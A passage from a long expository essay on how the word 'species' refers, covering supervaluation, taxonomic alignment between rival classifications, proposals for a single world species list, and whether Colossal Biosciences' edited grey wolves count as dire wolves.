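If ordinary speakers defer to experts on nature, Judd should probably have won, since his side had the zoologist. But the law regulated barrels of oil, and oil dealers were experts on what "fish oil" meant in the trade. The jurors could have accepted everything Mitchill said about whales and still decided for Maurice, because they had to decide what the law covered. The law's purpose also gives their verdict some support, since contaminated oil can harm a buyer whatever animal it came from.

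Riker's argument is weaker. A legislature may narrow a law because it covered too much, but it may also reword a law because a jury has misread it. Even if Riker was right about what the old law covered, it would not follow that whales were fish or that the word "fish" had a definite meaning outside the law.

### One word for two quantities

Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) offers an account of what an older word referred to before anyone decided. His example, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity theory distinguishes two quantities. An object's proper mass, *m₀*, is the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass is

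*m₀* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field argues that there is no fact about which quantity they meant, and that their word partly denoted both.

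The two quantities are nearly equal at everyday speeds. For a passenger jet they differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonians could accurately describe almost everything they measured without choosing between them. "Species" may have worked similarly. On Field's account, the word partly denoted interbreeding lineages, partly ecological lineages, and partly branches of the tree of descent. This made no difference when people compared lions with oaks, because all three put them in separate groups.

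Field also needs a rule for when a sentence containing such a word is true. His rule has the same form as supervaluation, a method that the philosopher Kit Fine applied to vague words in 1975. It has three steps:

1. List the admissible sharpenings of the word, meaning the acceptable ways of making it precise.
2. Work out whether the sentence is true on each sharpening.
3. If it is true on all of them, the sentence is true. If it is false on all of them, it is false. Otherwise it has no settled truth value.

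The table applies this to "these are the same species", using two sharpenings to keep it short. The oak entries assume that Van Valen was right about the oaks.

| Pair | Same interbreeding lineage | Same ecological lineage | "These are the same species" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two house cats | True | True | True |
| A cat and an oak | False | False | False |
| Quebec bur oak and nearby swamp white oak | True | False | No settled truth value |
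| Quebec bur oak and Texas bur oak | False | True | No settled truth value |
| Swamp white oak and Texas bur oak | False | False | False |

So the question "same species?" had a definite answer for the two cats, and for the cat and the oak, even if the person asking had never thought about what a species is, but it had no definite answer for the first pair of oaks. The oaks also no longer lead to a contradiction, as they did when sharing either kind of lineage was enough to make two trees the same species.

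Supervaluation gives up the assumption people normally make that if an "or" sentence is true, at least one of its halves is true. Take "the Quebec bur oak and the swamp white oak are the same species, or they are not". The first half is true on the interbreeding sharpening, and the second half is true on the ecological sharpening. The whole sentence is true on both sharpenings, so it counts as true. Neither half does, because each is true on only one sharpening.

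The same thing happens with numbers. The sentence "there is exactly one number of giraffe species" is true on every classification of giraffes. Defenders of supervaluation can therefore say that it is true, since it holds however anyone makes the word "species" precise. But a person who hears it will still want to know the number, and neither "there are three" nor "there are four" is true, nor is any other specific answer.

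### Which sharpenings to admit

The results depend on which sharpenings are included, and it is unclear which should be. On one candidate, two animals are the same species if their populations interbreed. Interbreeding is not transitive in the ring of greenish warblers, so the sentence "if A is the same species as B, and B is the same species as C, then A is the same species as C" is false on this sharpening. If the sharpening is included, supervaluation no longer counts that sentence as true, although people who ask about species take it for granted.

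Fine's version of the method can avoid the problem, because he requires sharpenings to preserve the connections between statements. For example, no admissible sharpening of "red" and "orange" can make one patch of paint both colours. If transitivity is a connection of this sort, then neither interbreeding between populations nor the 95 per cent rule is an admissible sharpening of "same species", although most microbiologists use the 95 per cent rule.

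A biologist could restore transitivity by treating the whole ring as one species, which puts the two Siberian forms in the same species, or by dividing it, which separates neighbours that interbreed freely. The older use of the word does not determine which to choose.

An even older sharpening causes a bigger problem. Before Darwin, two organisms belonged to the same species if they descended from the same original stock. Since all known life probably shares an ancestor, a cat and an oak are the same species on this sharpening. If it is admissible, "a cat and an oak are different species" is not true on every sharpening, and the method no longer gives a clear no to the question of whether they are the same species. It seems reasonable to exclude this sharpening because a cat and an oak are plainly different species, but then the list of admissible sharpenings depends on answers people already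 accept, so the method cannot justify those answers.

There may be no accepted answers in disputed cases. Kitcher accepts groupings based on similarity as species, whereas Ereshefsky accepts only lineages. They could therefore disagree about whether a sentence has a settled truth value, just as monists and pluralists disagree about whether it is true.

Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. If fish are animals that breathe with gills all their lives, he was right, because neither a whale nor a man is a fish. If fish are a complete branch of the tree of descent, he was also right, because mammals descend from fish and so both are fish. But oil dealers used "fish" for whales and not for men, so whether his sentence was true on every sharpening of the word depends on whether theirs is admissible.

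The difficulty is more serious for some verdicts than for others. Two clearly admissible sharpenings that disagree are enough to show that a sentence has no settled truth value, whatever other sharpenings there are. But to show that a sentence is true, one has to consider every admissible sharpening, including any that nobody has thought of yet. In practice, clear cases such as two house cats are secure, because no serious candidate puts them in different species.

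### Different references on different occasions

Field's account treats every use of the older word as equally indefinite. Starting in 1978, Philip Kitcher proposed that different uses of one word can refer to different things. His example is "dephlogisticated air", a term used by the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley. Chemists of the time thought that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned, and Priestley thought he had obtained air with the phlogiston removed. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist.

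Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he described what it was like to breathe the gas he had collected, but to nothing when he used it to mean whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher uses "reference potential" for the set of ways in which uses of a term can get their reference. He distinguishes two basic ways, by description and by something like pointing at a sample.

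Applied to species, this means that someone with the older idea may have asked a definite question on one occasion and an indefinite one on another. A breeder who wanted fertile offspring and asked whether two kinds of goose were the same species was asking about fertility. A gardener who asked the same about two kinds of bean may have wanted to know whether the difference would persist in plants grown from seed, which was Ray's test. Each question has a definite answer even if the word "species" has no single reference. Darwin complained to Hooker that naturalists meant different things by the word. His complaint fits Kitcher's account better than Field's, because it describes variation between speakers rather than indefiniteness in what each speaker meant.

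Critics object that there is no reliable way to tell what a particular use of a word refers to. Priestley could have had both the gas in front of him and his theory of it in mind when he spoke. Similarly, when Buffon wrote that the spaniel and the greyhound were one species, he might have been referring to groups that can have fertile offspring together or to groups with a common created origin.

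When a speaker has a practical purpose, like the breeder's, it is easier to tell what "species" refers to, because only one of the candidates would serve that purpose. A child at the zoo who asks out of curiosity whether reticulated and northern giraffes are the same species has no such purpose. Field's account seems to fit the child's question better, and on that account the question does not yet have a settled answer.

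## How taxonomists translate between rival classifications

Until August 2025, the IUCN used the name *Giraffa camelopardalis* for every giraffe. It now uses that name only for the northern giraffe. A search of old records for the name will therefore also return Masai and southern giraffes, although nobody mislabelled an animal. Taxonomists face this problem whenever they combine records made under different classifications. They have a method of translating between classifications without deciding which one is right.

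### What a type specimen settles

The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) publishes the code that governs animal names. Plants and bacteria have their own codes. Under the zoological code, a name belongs to its type specimen, as the name *T. rex* does to Osborn's fossil. ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions* requires anyone who has named a new animal species since 2000 to designate a type. If taxonomists place two types in one species, the species normally takes the older name.

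The code determines a group's name "whatever taxonomic limits and rank are given to it", and its rules may not restrict taxonomic judgement, so taxonomists decide how far a species extends. If two taxonomists include the same type in a species, and neither species includes the type of an older name, they must use the same name, even if one species includes a hundred times as many animals as the other. The shared type guarantees only that the two groups have at least one specimen in common.

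Biologists often write an author and a year after a Latin name, but these identify who published the name, not whose boundary for the group the writer is using. In 1995 the botanist Walter Berendsohn introduced a way to add this information. The writer puts "sec.", short for the Latin *secundum* ("according to"), after the name and then cites a source. For example, "*Microcebus griseorufus* Kollmann 1910 sec. Groves 2005" refers to a mouse lemur, a small primate from Madagascar. Kollmann published the name in 1910, and the primatologist Colin Groves drew the boundary in 2005. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) uses this convention.

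### Five ways two groups can be related

Once every group has a label that includes its source, a taxonomist can state how any two groups are related. There are five possibilities:

- They have the same extent, so every member of one is a member of the other.
- The first includes the second and has other members too.
- The first is included in the second, which has other members too.
- They overlap, so they share some members but each also has members that the other lacks.
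- They are disjoint, so they share no members.

Exactly one of these relations holds between any two groups that have members. Computer scientists call the set RCC-5, after the Region Connection Calculus, a logic for reasoning about regions of space.

Suppose frogs live in five valleys, numbered 1 to 5. Biologists have published three names for them, each tied to a type specimen: *alba* from valley 1, *brunnea* from valley 3 and *cana* from valley 5. Two taxonomists, Hill and Marsh, each recognise three species. They disagree only about the frogs of valley 2, which breed freely with those of valley 1 but live in ponds, as those of valley 3 do. Hill classifies by interbreeding and groups them with the frogs of valley 1, while Marsh classifies by habitat and groups them with those of valley 3.

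| | *alba* sec. Marsh (valley 1) | *brunnea* sec. Marsh (valleys 2 and 3) | *cana* sec. Marsh (valleys 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *alba* sec. Hill (valleys 1 and 2) | Includes | Overlaps | Disjoint |
| *brunnea* sec. Hill (valley 3) | Disjoint | Is included in | Disjoint |
| *cana* sec. Hill (valleys 4 and 5) | Disjoint | Disjoint | Same extent |

Hill and Marsh use the same three names, but only *cana* refers to the same group in both classifications, so comparing the names alone would overstate their agreement.

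A museum curator can use the table to translate labels. A frog that Marsh labelled *alba* is also *alba* according to Hill, and a frog that Hill labelled *brunnea* is also *brunnea* according to Marsh. If Hill labelled a frog *alba*, the curator has to check where it came from, because Marsh would call it *alba* if it came from valley 1 and *brunnea* if it came from valley 2. If the record of where it came from is lost, the curator may be unable to translate the label, even though the relation between the groups is known exactly.

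Hill and Marsh can both accept every entry in the table and agree that *alba* according to Hill lives in two valleys and *alba* according to Marsh lives in one. They still disagree about whether to classify the frogs of valley 2 by breeding or by way of life.

### Two lists of the primates

Franz and colleagues applied this method to the primate chapters in the second (1993) and third (2005) editions of *Mammal Species of the World*. Groves wrote both chapters. The 1993 list has 317 groups, including 233 species, and the 2005 list has 483, including 376 species.

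The researchers stated 402 relations by hand, mostly between species. They worked from the synonyms and comments in the two lists, and consulted the original research where these were not enough. A computer program then derived the rest. For example, species on the same list never overlap, so a 2005 species that is included in one 1993 species must be disjoint from all the others. The program also treated each genus as consisting of exactly the species listed in it, so it could work out relations between genera from those between species. It found one consistent set of relations for all 153,111 pairs of groups (317 × 483). About 97 per cent of these pairs are disjoint, such as a lemur species and a gorilla species. The program's more useful results concern the remaining 4,034.

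Franz and colleagues then counted the pairs of groups at the same rank that had the same name, the same extent or both.

| Name in the two lists | How the 2005 group compares with the 1993 group | Species | All ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same extent | 151 | 203 |
| Same | Smaller | 55 | 62 |
| Same | Larger | 1 | 13 |
| Same | Overlapping | 0 | 3 |
| Different | Same extent | 17 | 19 |

Of the 281 pairs that shared a name, 78 (28 per cent) referred to different groups. For species alone, it was 56 of 207 (27 per cent). Franz and colleagues report nearly one in three, but their figure includes the 19 groups that kept the same extent and changed name.

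Most of the changes came from splitting. The 2005 list has 143 more species than the 1993 list, and Groves created 119 of these by redrawing boundaries among animals that biologists already knew. For instance, he split the grey mouse lemur, *Microcebus murinus*, into three species, one of which kept the old name. In a few cases he merged species, such as reducing four species of night monkey to two.

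Changes in classification affect anyone who uses older records. In November 2015, a search for *Microcebus murinus* in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database of specimens and sightings, returned about 540 records dating from 1883 to 2011. If every record cited either the 1993 or the 2005 list, a program could convert the 2005 identifications to 1993 ones without further information, because the 1993 species includes all three of the later ones. Converting the 1993 identifications to 2005 ones would require more information, such as where each animal was found.

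The other 24 additional species are based almost entirely on specimens that became available after the 1993 list went to press. Franz and colleagues treated them as falling outside every group on that list, so the order Primates counts as larger in 2005 than in 1993, and "Primates" is one of the 78 names whose extent changed. This is odd, since Groves would surely have called a newly discovered mouse lemur a primate in 1993. Franz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that defining the order by a feature, such as the bony floor of the primate ear, would give it the same extent in both lists. They compared members instead because neither list describes the features of its larger groups. The choice matters mostly for genera and larger groups, so the figure for species is probably more reliable.

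Names have been less stable in some other groups. Franz and Thau (2010), in *Biological Taxonomy and Ontology Development*, cite a comparison of twelve classifications of German mosses published between 1927 and 2000. Only 13.3 per cent of the 1,548 groups in the latest classification had kept the same name and boundary throughout. Across eight classifications of North American plants from 1933 to 2006, 55 per cent of the groups now accepted had remained stable. Both comparisons cover more classifications and a much longer period than the primate study, so names had more opportunity to change.

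### The case for one world list

If everyone used the same list, much of this translation would be unnecessary. Garnett, Christidis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* that biologists should create one. Without it, they say, people with no training in taxonomy have to choose between competing lists without understanding why the lists differ. Others rely on regional guides without realising they are out of date. Conservation funding and controls on wildlife trade can also depend on whether a list recognises a species.

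Garnett and colleagues argue that a scientific body can rule on species boundaries while the debate continues, just as the International Astronomical Union ruled in 2006 that Pluto was not a full planet. They accept that taxonomists can legitimately draw different boundaries from the same data, and they don't claim that a single list would settle where the boundaries really are.

"Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species" proposes ten principles to prevent such a list from becoming an official doctrine. Taxonomists would remain free to publish rival classifications, and the standards for recognising a species could vary between groups of organisms. The list's editors would explain their decisions and keep dated copies of earlier versions, so that a law could refer to one version while the current list changed.

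By 2019 the Catalogue of Life combined 173 databases, each covering a particular group of organisms. *A Higher Level Classification of All Living Organisms* describes the Catalogue's overall classification as a consensus that includes "practical compromises" between experts, and says the classification is neither phylogenetic nor evolutionary. AviList now provides a unified list for birds.

### The case for coordinating disagreement

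Sterner, Witteveen and Franz (2020) argue in *Coordinating dissent as an alternative to consensus classification* that biologists can share data reliably without agreeing on what their terms cover. Many biomedical databases depend on agreed definitions, so that everyone who records a cell type or a disease means the same thing by it. Taxonomists instead agree on rules for applying names, which let them tell whether they are disagreeing about the boundary of one group or discussing two different groups. Sterner and colleagues think that definitions are the better basis where scientists mostly agree about meanings, and that rules for applying terms are better where they do not.

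An earlier draft of their paper, *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*, describes one test for consensus on definitions. In 2018 the OBO Foundry, which coordinates biomedical vocabularies, considered a question settled if several independent laboratories had reached the same conclusion over a year and less than 10 per cent of published opinion disagreed. The Foundry advised database editors to leave out a controversial term, or choose one view and note the controversy. Disputed species would often fail this test, and leaving them out would be unhelpful to anyone studying them.

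The draft's main argument against imposing a consensus is that it limits how accurately a database can combine records. Matching records by name mixes groups with different boundaries, and the errors are worse for organisms with a more complicated taxonomic history. A list of synonyms doesn't solve this, because one name can refer to several groups and one group can have several names. The draft cites a study of 151 classifications of birds published between 1886 and 2014, in which only 11 of 19,260 combinations of name and meaning were used consistently by all the authorities. Because a single dissenting classification is enough to rule out a combination, this result greatly exaggerates how often any two ornithologists disagree.

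Even a consensus list changes over time. *Mammal Species of the World* was already the standard reference for mammals, yet more than a quarter of the primate species names shared by two of its editions changed meaning from one to the other. Anyone who adopts a world list will eventually have to align its current version with its older ones.

The two proposals are more compatible than they seem. Garnett and colleagues want permanent, dated versions of the list, and a dated version is the kind of source that should follow "sec." after a name. A world list could also reduce the work of alignment. Aligning four bird lists with one another takes six comparisons, but aligning each with AviList takes only four.

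Comparing lists through a third one can lose information, though. If a species on one list and a species on another both fall within the same AviList species, the two could cover the same birds, one could include the other, they could partly overlap, or they could have no birds in common. Finding the exact relation requires smaller units that no list splits, like the valleys in the frog example.

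For a customs officer enforcing a trade ban, one official list is probably better than several aligned ones, because the officer needs a single decision. But a researcher who wants to know which mouse lemurs a museum meant by *Microcebus murinus* in 1995 also needs a record of the source the museum used and an alignment of that source with the current list. Sterner and colleagues admit that alignments take a great deal of work to produce and maintain, and that this work is smallest when a single classification suits everyone.

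### What alignment cannot do

Alignment relies on experts to state the relations. Franz and colleagues stress that the 402 relations they supplied are not "objective", and that other people might align the same two lists differently. The program can detect contradictions among the relations, but not a mistake that is consistent with everything else.

An expert who is unsure can give the program several options, for example that one group either has the same extent as another or includes it. If the expert knows only that two groups share a type, the expert can rule out "disjoint" but not the other four relations. With many such pairs, the program returns a large number of possible alignments, which may be little more informative than the names alone.

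Alignment also does not show which classification a person should use. *Verbalizing phylogenomic conflict*, which aligns competing evolutionary trees of birds, does not judge which tree is closer to the truth, and it adopts the rule that only groups from the same source can be called the same. Under this rule, a visitor who asks whether the frogs in valleys 1 and 2 are the same species can learn that they are according to Hill but not according to Marsh. Both answers are correct, but she has probably never heard of either taxonomist, and the alignment does not show whether she wanted to know which frogs breed with each other or which ones live in the same way.

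## What an honest answer to "same species?" contains

The visitor who asked about the frogs of valleys 1 and 2 got two correct answers and still did not learn what she wanted to know. Anyone who knows the biology has to turn verdicts like these into a reply, and there are at least six ways to do it. Suppose someone asks whether northern and reticulated giraffes are the same species. Zoos have often bred the two together, the 2020 analysis that counted three species put them in one, and the IUCN has treated them as two since August 2025. A person who knows all this could:

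1. choose one concept silently: "No."
2. choose one and name it: "No, not in the classification the IUCN adopted in 2025."
3. give every verdict: "Yes if there are three species of giraffe, no if there are four or five, and yes if you go by breeding in zoos."
4. infer the asker's purpose and answer that: "They can have calves together."
5. ask what she wants to know: "Are you hoping to pair them?"
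6. decline to choose: "That question has no single answer."

Four people might ask whether two giraffes are the same species. A child asks at the zoo, a breeder asks before pairing a northern bull with a reticulated cow, and a conservation officer asks when dividing money among giraffe populations. A judge asks while trying a trader who imported a reticulated giraffe's skin, under a hypothetical 2015 law that bans trade in *Giraffa camelopardalis*. Even a true answer misleads these people if it leaves them expecting something false.

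### Six answers to four people

The child will probably be content with a bare "no", but if she has learned that different species cannot have young together, she will now believe something false about giraffes. The breeder may make the same mistake and give up a pairing that would have worked. A bare "yes" could do her more harm, because she might produce calves of mixed ancestry that a conservation programme cannot use. The officer would not know that the answer he received dates only from 2025. The judge would be worst off, because the IUCN used *Giraffa camelopardalis* for every giraffe in 2015, and a "no" based on the new classification could free a trader whom the legislature meant to punish.

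Naming the classification makes the answer slightly longer but much more useful to the officer and the judge. The officer can check whether the source has changed, and the judge can see that it is ten years newer than the law she is applying. The breeder gains little, since she can't tell from the IUCN's name whether the animals will breed. The child learns that somebody decided the matter, but not why.

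A judge may need every verdict, because the lawyers on each side will bring up the ones that suit them, but a full list is far too much for the child. A list also gives each verdict equal weight, although the IUCN's specialists drew on more kinds of evidence than the 2020 analysis did. The literature contains more than twenty species concepts, so whoever draws up the list has to leave some out, which is again an unstated choice.

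Answering a question according to its inferred purpose works very well when the purpose is obvious. The breeder's purpose seems obvious but isn't. "They can have calves together" is what she needs if she wants calves for her own zoo, but it misleads her if she breeds for a programme that keeps the two populations apart. She would not notice that the answer rests on a wrong guess about her purpose, because the answer is true. The person answering can reduce the risk by stating the guess, for example, "If you're asking whether they'll breed, yes."

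Asking the breeder why she wants to know avoids guessing her purpose, but it takes another exchange. She can easily say whether she hopes to pair the animals. "What do you mean by 'species'?" is harder for her to answer, because she asked without knowing the theory. The officer can say whether he is counting populations or applying a rule. The child may have no purpose beyond curiosity, and the judge cannot speak for the legislature. People who write museum labels and printed lists cannot ask each reader's purpose.

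If both classifications are admissible ways of making "species" precise, it is true that the question has no single answer for these two giraffes. But the breeder and the officer can't use that answer, and the child may conclude from it that nobody knows much about giraffes. People may also wrongly infer that any answer is as good as any other. Three, four and five are all defensible counts of giraffe species, but no serious concept puts a giraffe and a lion in one species. In 2025 a company relied on something close to this false inference.

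### What Colossal Biosciences made

The dire wolf, *Aenocyon dirus*, was a large predator that lived in the Americas until roughly 10,000 to 13,000 years ago. On 7 April 2025, Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company in Dallas, announced "the rebirth of the once extinct dire wolf", a phrase repeated in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. The company presented three white pups: Romulus and Remus, born in October 2024, and Khaleesi, born in January 2025.

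Colossal's scientists sequenced DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. They grew cells from a grey wolf's blood, edited the cells' DNA and put the nuclei into dog egg cells. Surrogate dogs carried the embryos. According to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, the team made 20 changes in 14 places in the genome. The company says that 15 of them match sequences in the fossils. It intended the other five, which include changes affecting coat colour and size, to reproduce dire wolf traits using variants that grey wolves already have. By August 2025 it had not released the full list of changes.

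Colossal says grey wolf and dire wolf DNA is 99.5 per cent similar. Nic Rawlence, a palaeogeneticist at the University of Otago, pointed out that this still leaves 12,235,000 differences. Fifteen edits would remove about one in 800,000 of them. That ratio probably exaggerates how different the edited animals are from dire wolves, because most genetic differences between related animals have no visible effect and the company chose genes that it thinks shaped the dire wolf's appearance. But nobody knows how many of the remaining 12 million differences matter.

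A journalist from The Free Press asked Ben Lamm, Colossal's chief executive, whether the pups had all the same DNA as the old dire wolves. He answered, "Ninety-nine point five percent." An unedited grey wolf would share the same percentage of its DNA with dire wolves.

### Where dire wolves came from

In 2021 Angela Perri and colleagues, including Beth Shapiro, who later became Colossal's chief scientist, published the first study of dire wolf genomes. They concluded that dire wolves belonged to a separate lineage and resembled grey wolves because both had adapted to similar ways of life. Live Science's *Colossal's de-extincted 'dire wolf' isn't a dire wolf* puts the split at roughly 6 million years ago, about as long ago as the split between humans and chimpanzees.

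Colossal's team revised this picture with its better DNA. In an April 2025 preprint, described by National Geographic, the team proposes that the dire wolf lineage arose about 4.5 million years ago, when an early canid, perhaps similar to today's bush dogs, interbred with one closer to the group that contains wolves, jackals and dholes. Scientific American reports that, on this account, the dire wolf's closest living relatives are wolves, coyotes and dholes. That makes a grey wolf a more reasonable starting point for the edits, but dire wolves were still, as the company itself said, "not simply an ancient version of today's gray wolves".

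### The defence from species concepts

Colossal's published Q&A on whether its animals are really dire wolves begins, "The short answer is yes". The company then lists the biological, morphological, phylogenetic and ecological species concepts, notes that biologists don't agree on a single definition, and concludes that the science of defining species supports its position. Shapiro told New Scientist that the company used the morphological concept, which defines species by physical form.

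The fact that biologists disagree about definitions supports the company only if one of the definitions gives the answer it wants.

| Concept | What it requires of the pups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | They have the form of a dire wolf | They are large and pale, but biologists know dire wolves mainly from bones and teeth |
| Biological | They could breed with dire wolves and are isolated from grey wolves | Nobody can test the first, and nothing suggests the second |
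| Ecological | They occupy the dire wolf's niche | They live on a fenced reserve, and the mammoths and giant ground sloths are gone |
| Phylogenetic | They descend from dire wolves | They are clones of a grey wolf |

The morphological concept is therefore the only one of the four under which the answer has much chance of being yes, and the evidence for that was thin. In June 2025 Colossal reported that the two males weighed around 40 kilograms, about 20 per cent more than a standard grey wolf of their age. All three animals were cloned from one donor, which could account for some of the extra weight. Tom Gilbert, who advises Colossal and helped write the preprint, said there was "no chance in hell" that a dire wolf looked like the pups. He agrees with scientists who think it would have looked like a slightly larger coyote. Colossal replies that variants in both fossil genomes would have produced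 light fur.

Resemblance also gives odd results if Colossal applies it consistently. Buffon's spaniel and greyhound differ more in form than many wild species do from each other, so a zoologist who went by looks alone would classify them as two species. Nothing in the company's statements suggests that it would accept that classification.

Colossal has given conflicting accounts of the ecological concept. The Free Press interview with Lamm includes the claim that the animal "fills the same ecological niche" as the dire wolf. But in a document meant to show that the project follows the IUCN's principles on substitutes for extinct species, Colossal grants that grey wolves now effectively fill the dire wolf's role and calls its own animals "proxy dire wolves". It also accepts that significant genetic and physical differences from the original species are inevitable.

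### The reply of the canid specialists

On 18 April 2025, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the IUCN's experts on wild dogs and wolves, stated in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The group took this position because it saw no evidence that the pups differ in form from grey wolves and resemble dire wolves, and because it thinks knowledge of an extinct animal's behaviour, appearance and ecology is inherently limited.

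The second reason counts against both sides, because biologists who know too little about dire wolves to confirm a likeness also know too little to rule one out. But the company made the claim, so it has to supply the evidence. The group also rejected "proxy", the company's fallback word, because under the IUCN's principles a substitute should restore an ecological function, and the dire wolf's niche no longer exists. Colossal reads the same principles as endorsing functional equivalents over faithful replicas. That reading is fair but incomplete, and Colossal says in its own document that ecological replacement is not its main goal.

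The specialists feared that the announcement would harm living animals. According to The Conversation's *Some companies claim they can 'resurrect' species* (2026), within two days of the announcement Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, used the idea of resurrection to justify weaker environmental protection, suggesting that people "pick your favourite species and call up Colossal". He may have wanted weaker protection anyway, but his remark shows the mistake that the officer among the four askers could make by taking "the dire wolf is back" to mean that a lost species can be replaced.

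### Later statements and new pups

In May 2025 Shapiro told New Scientist, "Our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned." She said the company had been open about this from the beginning and that "dire wolves" was a colloquial name. A company spokesperson told Live Science that the edits had "brought back the dire wolf", that species are "ultimately a human construct", and that other scientists may call the animals whatever they like.

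Shapiro and the spokesperson agree about the edits but disagree about whether "dire wolf" is a nickname or a claim about what the animals are. Love Dalén, another of Colossal's scientific advisers, sided with Shapiro, calling the dispute "a storm in a teacup" about a common name. Common names are often loose, as with "koala bear", but a nickname cannot support the claim that a species is no longer extinct.

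*Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction* (Nield, 2026) summarises an argument that Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels, of Wheaton College in Massachusetts, made in *Biology Letters* in 2026. They argue that extinction ends a lineage, so even a highly accurate genome would recover only a partial snapshot of one organism. They call the mistake of equating a genome with a lineage "lineage-genome conflation". They think preserved cells offer a better route to de-extinction, as when scientists cloned the Pyrenean ibex in 2003, although the newborn soon died.

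A defender of de-extinction can reply that organisms receive their lineage through their genes, however long ago the parent died. A calf conceived from frozen sperm, for example, belongs to its father's species. This is a reasonable account of the ibex, but it would be harder to apply if scientists read a whole dire wolf genome from fossils and wrote it into a living cell, because only the sequence would pass from the old animals to the new ones. Colossal's pups don't raise that difficulty, since nearly all of their DNA comes from a grey wolf by ordinary copying.

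On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more males, Baer and Ghost, cloned from a second grey wolf. Kluger (2026), in *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest to Bring Back*, calls them dire wolves, while National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) describes them as animals "genetically engineered to resemble" dire wolves. Shapiro wants to learn whether the same edits have effects of the same size in a different wolf, which tests the edits better than the first three clones could. The company also hopes for a captive population that breeds by itself, but at present none of the five animals can bear young. Khaleesi looks female but has a male's chromosomes and cannot reproduce.

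If the company succeeds, the reserve will hold canids that breed with one another but are walled off from other wolves. Mayr's definition would still count them as grey wolves if they would breed with grey wolves outside. De Queiroz's definition might eventually count them as a new species, but not as *Aenocyon dirus*.

### When a convenient definition deceives

Colossal's defenders could appeal to an argument by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), he imagines a biologist who tells King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon answers that his word groups animals by where they live, which suits the officials who have to catch them. Alexander thinks Solomon is not mistaken, because there are facts about whether a whale has fins or hair but no further fact about whether it is a fish, and people may draw the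 boundary where it serves them. His main subject is gender, but the argument is general. It would also have supported James Maurice, the New York inspector who went to court claiming that whale oil counted as fish oil.

Zack Davis, a writer on the philosophy of language, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that people use categories to make predictions. Someone who hears that an animal is a fish infers things about it that she has not seen, and some boundaries make those inferences more reliable than others. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), he distinguishes two ways purposes can influence a category. People may care about predicting different things, so a fisherman and an anatomist can reasonably group whales differently. People may also prefer a boundary because of what listeners will believe when they hear the word, which Davis argues works against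 the listener.

Solomon passes Davis's test because his officials know what his word means and the word helps them find whales. Alexander could accept most of this, since he does not defend anyone who gets the facts about whales wrong. He and Davis disagree more about how much people are entitled to infer from a word before anyone redefines it.

Someone who hears that an animal is a dire wolf will expect it to have a dire wolf's skull, instincts and ancestry, not just its size. One way to check whether a company relies on such expectations is to replace the term with its definition. "We have made a grey wolf with 20 edits, intended to make it larger and paler" is true, but it would have persuaded few people that extinction is reversible.

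Colossal's strongest defence is that it disclosed its method, reporting the 20 edits in its first press release. In a video that April, Shapiro said that "proxy dire wolves" would also be correct. Critics answer that disclosure is not enough when the main claim contradicts what was disclosed. Coltman, Mitchell and colleagues called the project a "dangerous deception" in *Colossal Bioscience’s attempt to de-extinct the dire wolf* (2025).

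The announcement misled people because it used two terms in incompatible senses. The company justified the name "dire wolf" by resemblance, but "brought back from extinction" is true only if the new animals belong to the species that died out. The company also redefined "de-extinction". Why Evolution Is True's *Colossal Biosciences’ new and wonky concept of “de-extinction” won’t work* (2025) quotes the company setting aside "yesterday's definition" in favour of "functional de-extinction", which requires an organism that resembles an extinct species and is genetically similar to it. An ordinary grey wolf already meets much of that definition.

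Whether the company meant to deceive is harder to establish. It described its animals more cautiously to the IUCN than to the press, which suggests it knew the difference, though most organisations write more carefully for specialists. Lamm told Nature that the coverage was overwhelmingly positive and that he "wouldn't change one thing". By then the criticism had shown him how readers were taking the claim, so ignorance is not much of an excuse from that point on.

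### A law that defines the word for itself

Legislators can avoid some of this trouble by defining the word they use. In the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, as amended in 1978, "species" includes any subspecies of fish, wildlife or plants, and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species that "interbreeds when mature". Under a 1996 policy, the agencies that apply the Act ask whether a population is discrete from the rest of its species and significant to it. An international border can make a population discrete if the countries on either side manage the animals differently. Wolves that breed with one another across the Canadian border can therefore belong to two "species" under the Act.

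The US Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies. No biologist would propose that as a species concept, but it doesn't mislead anyone who reads the definition. It also makes some of the hardest biological questions unimportant in court. In November 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed protecting several kinds of giraffe separately, while the IUCN still counted one species. The Service did not have to wait for agreement on the number of species, because the Act let it protect subspecies.

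The Act's clause on populations covers only vertebrates, so the beetles on opposite banks of the river could not gain separate protection until taxonomists recognised them as subspecies or species. The Act also leaves the boundaries of those groups to biologists, who can revise them. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues reported in 2025 that the snail darter is a population of another species, the stargazing darter. The fish could probably still have qualified as a distinct population, because the Act's original definition also covered groups smaller than a species.

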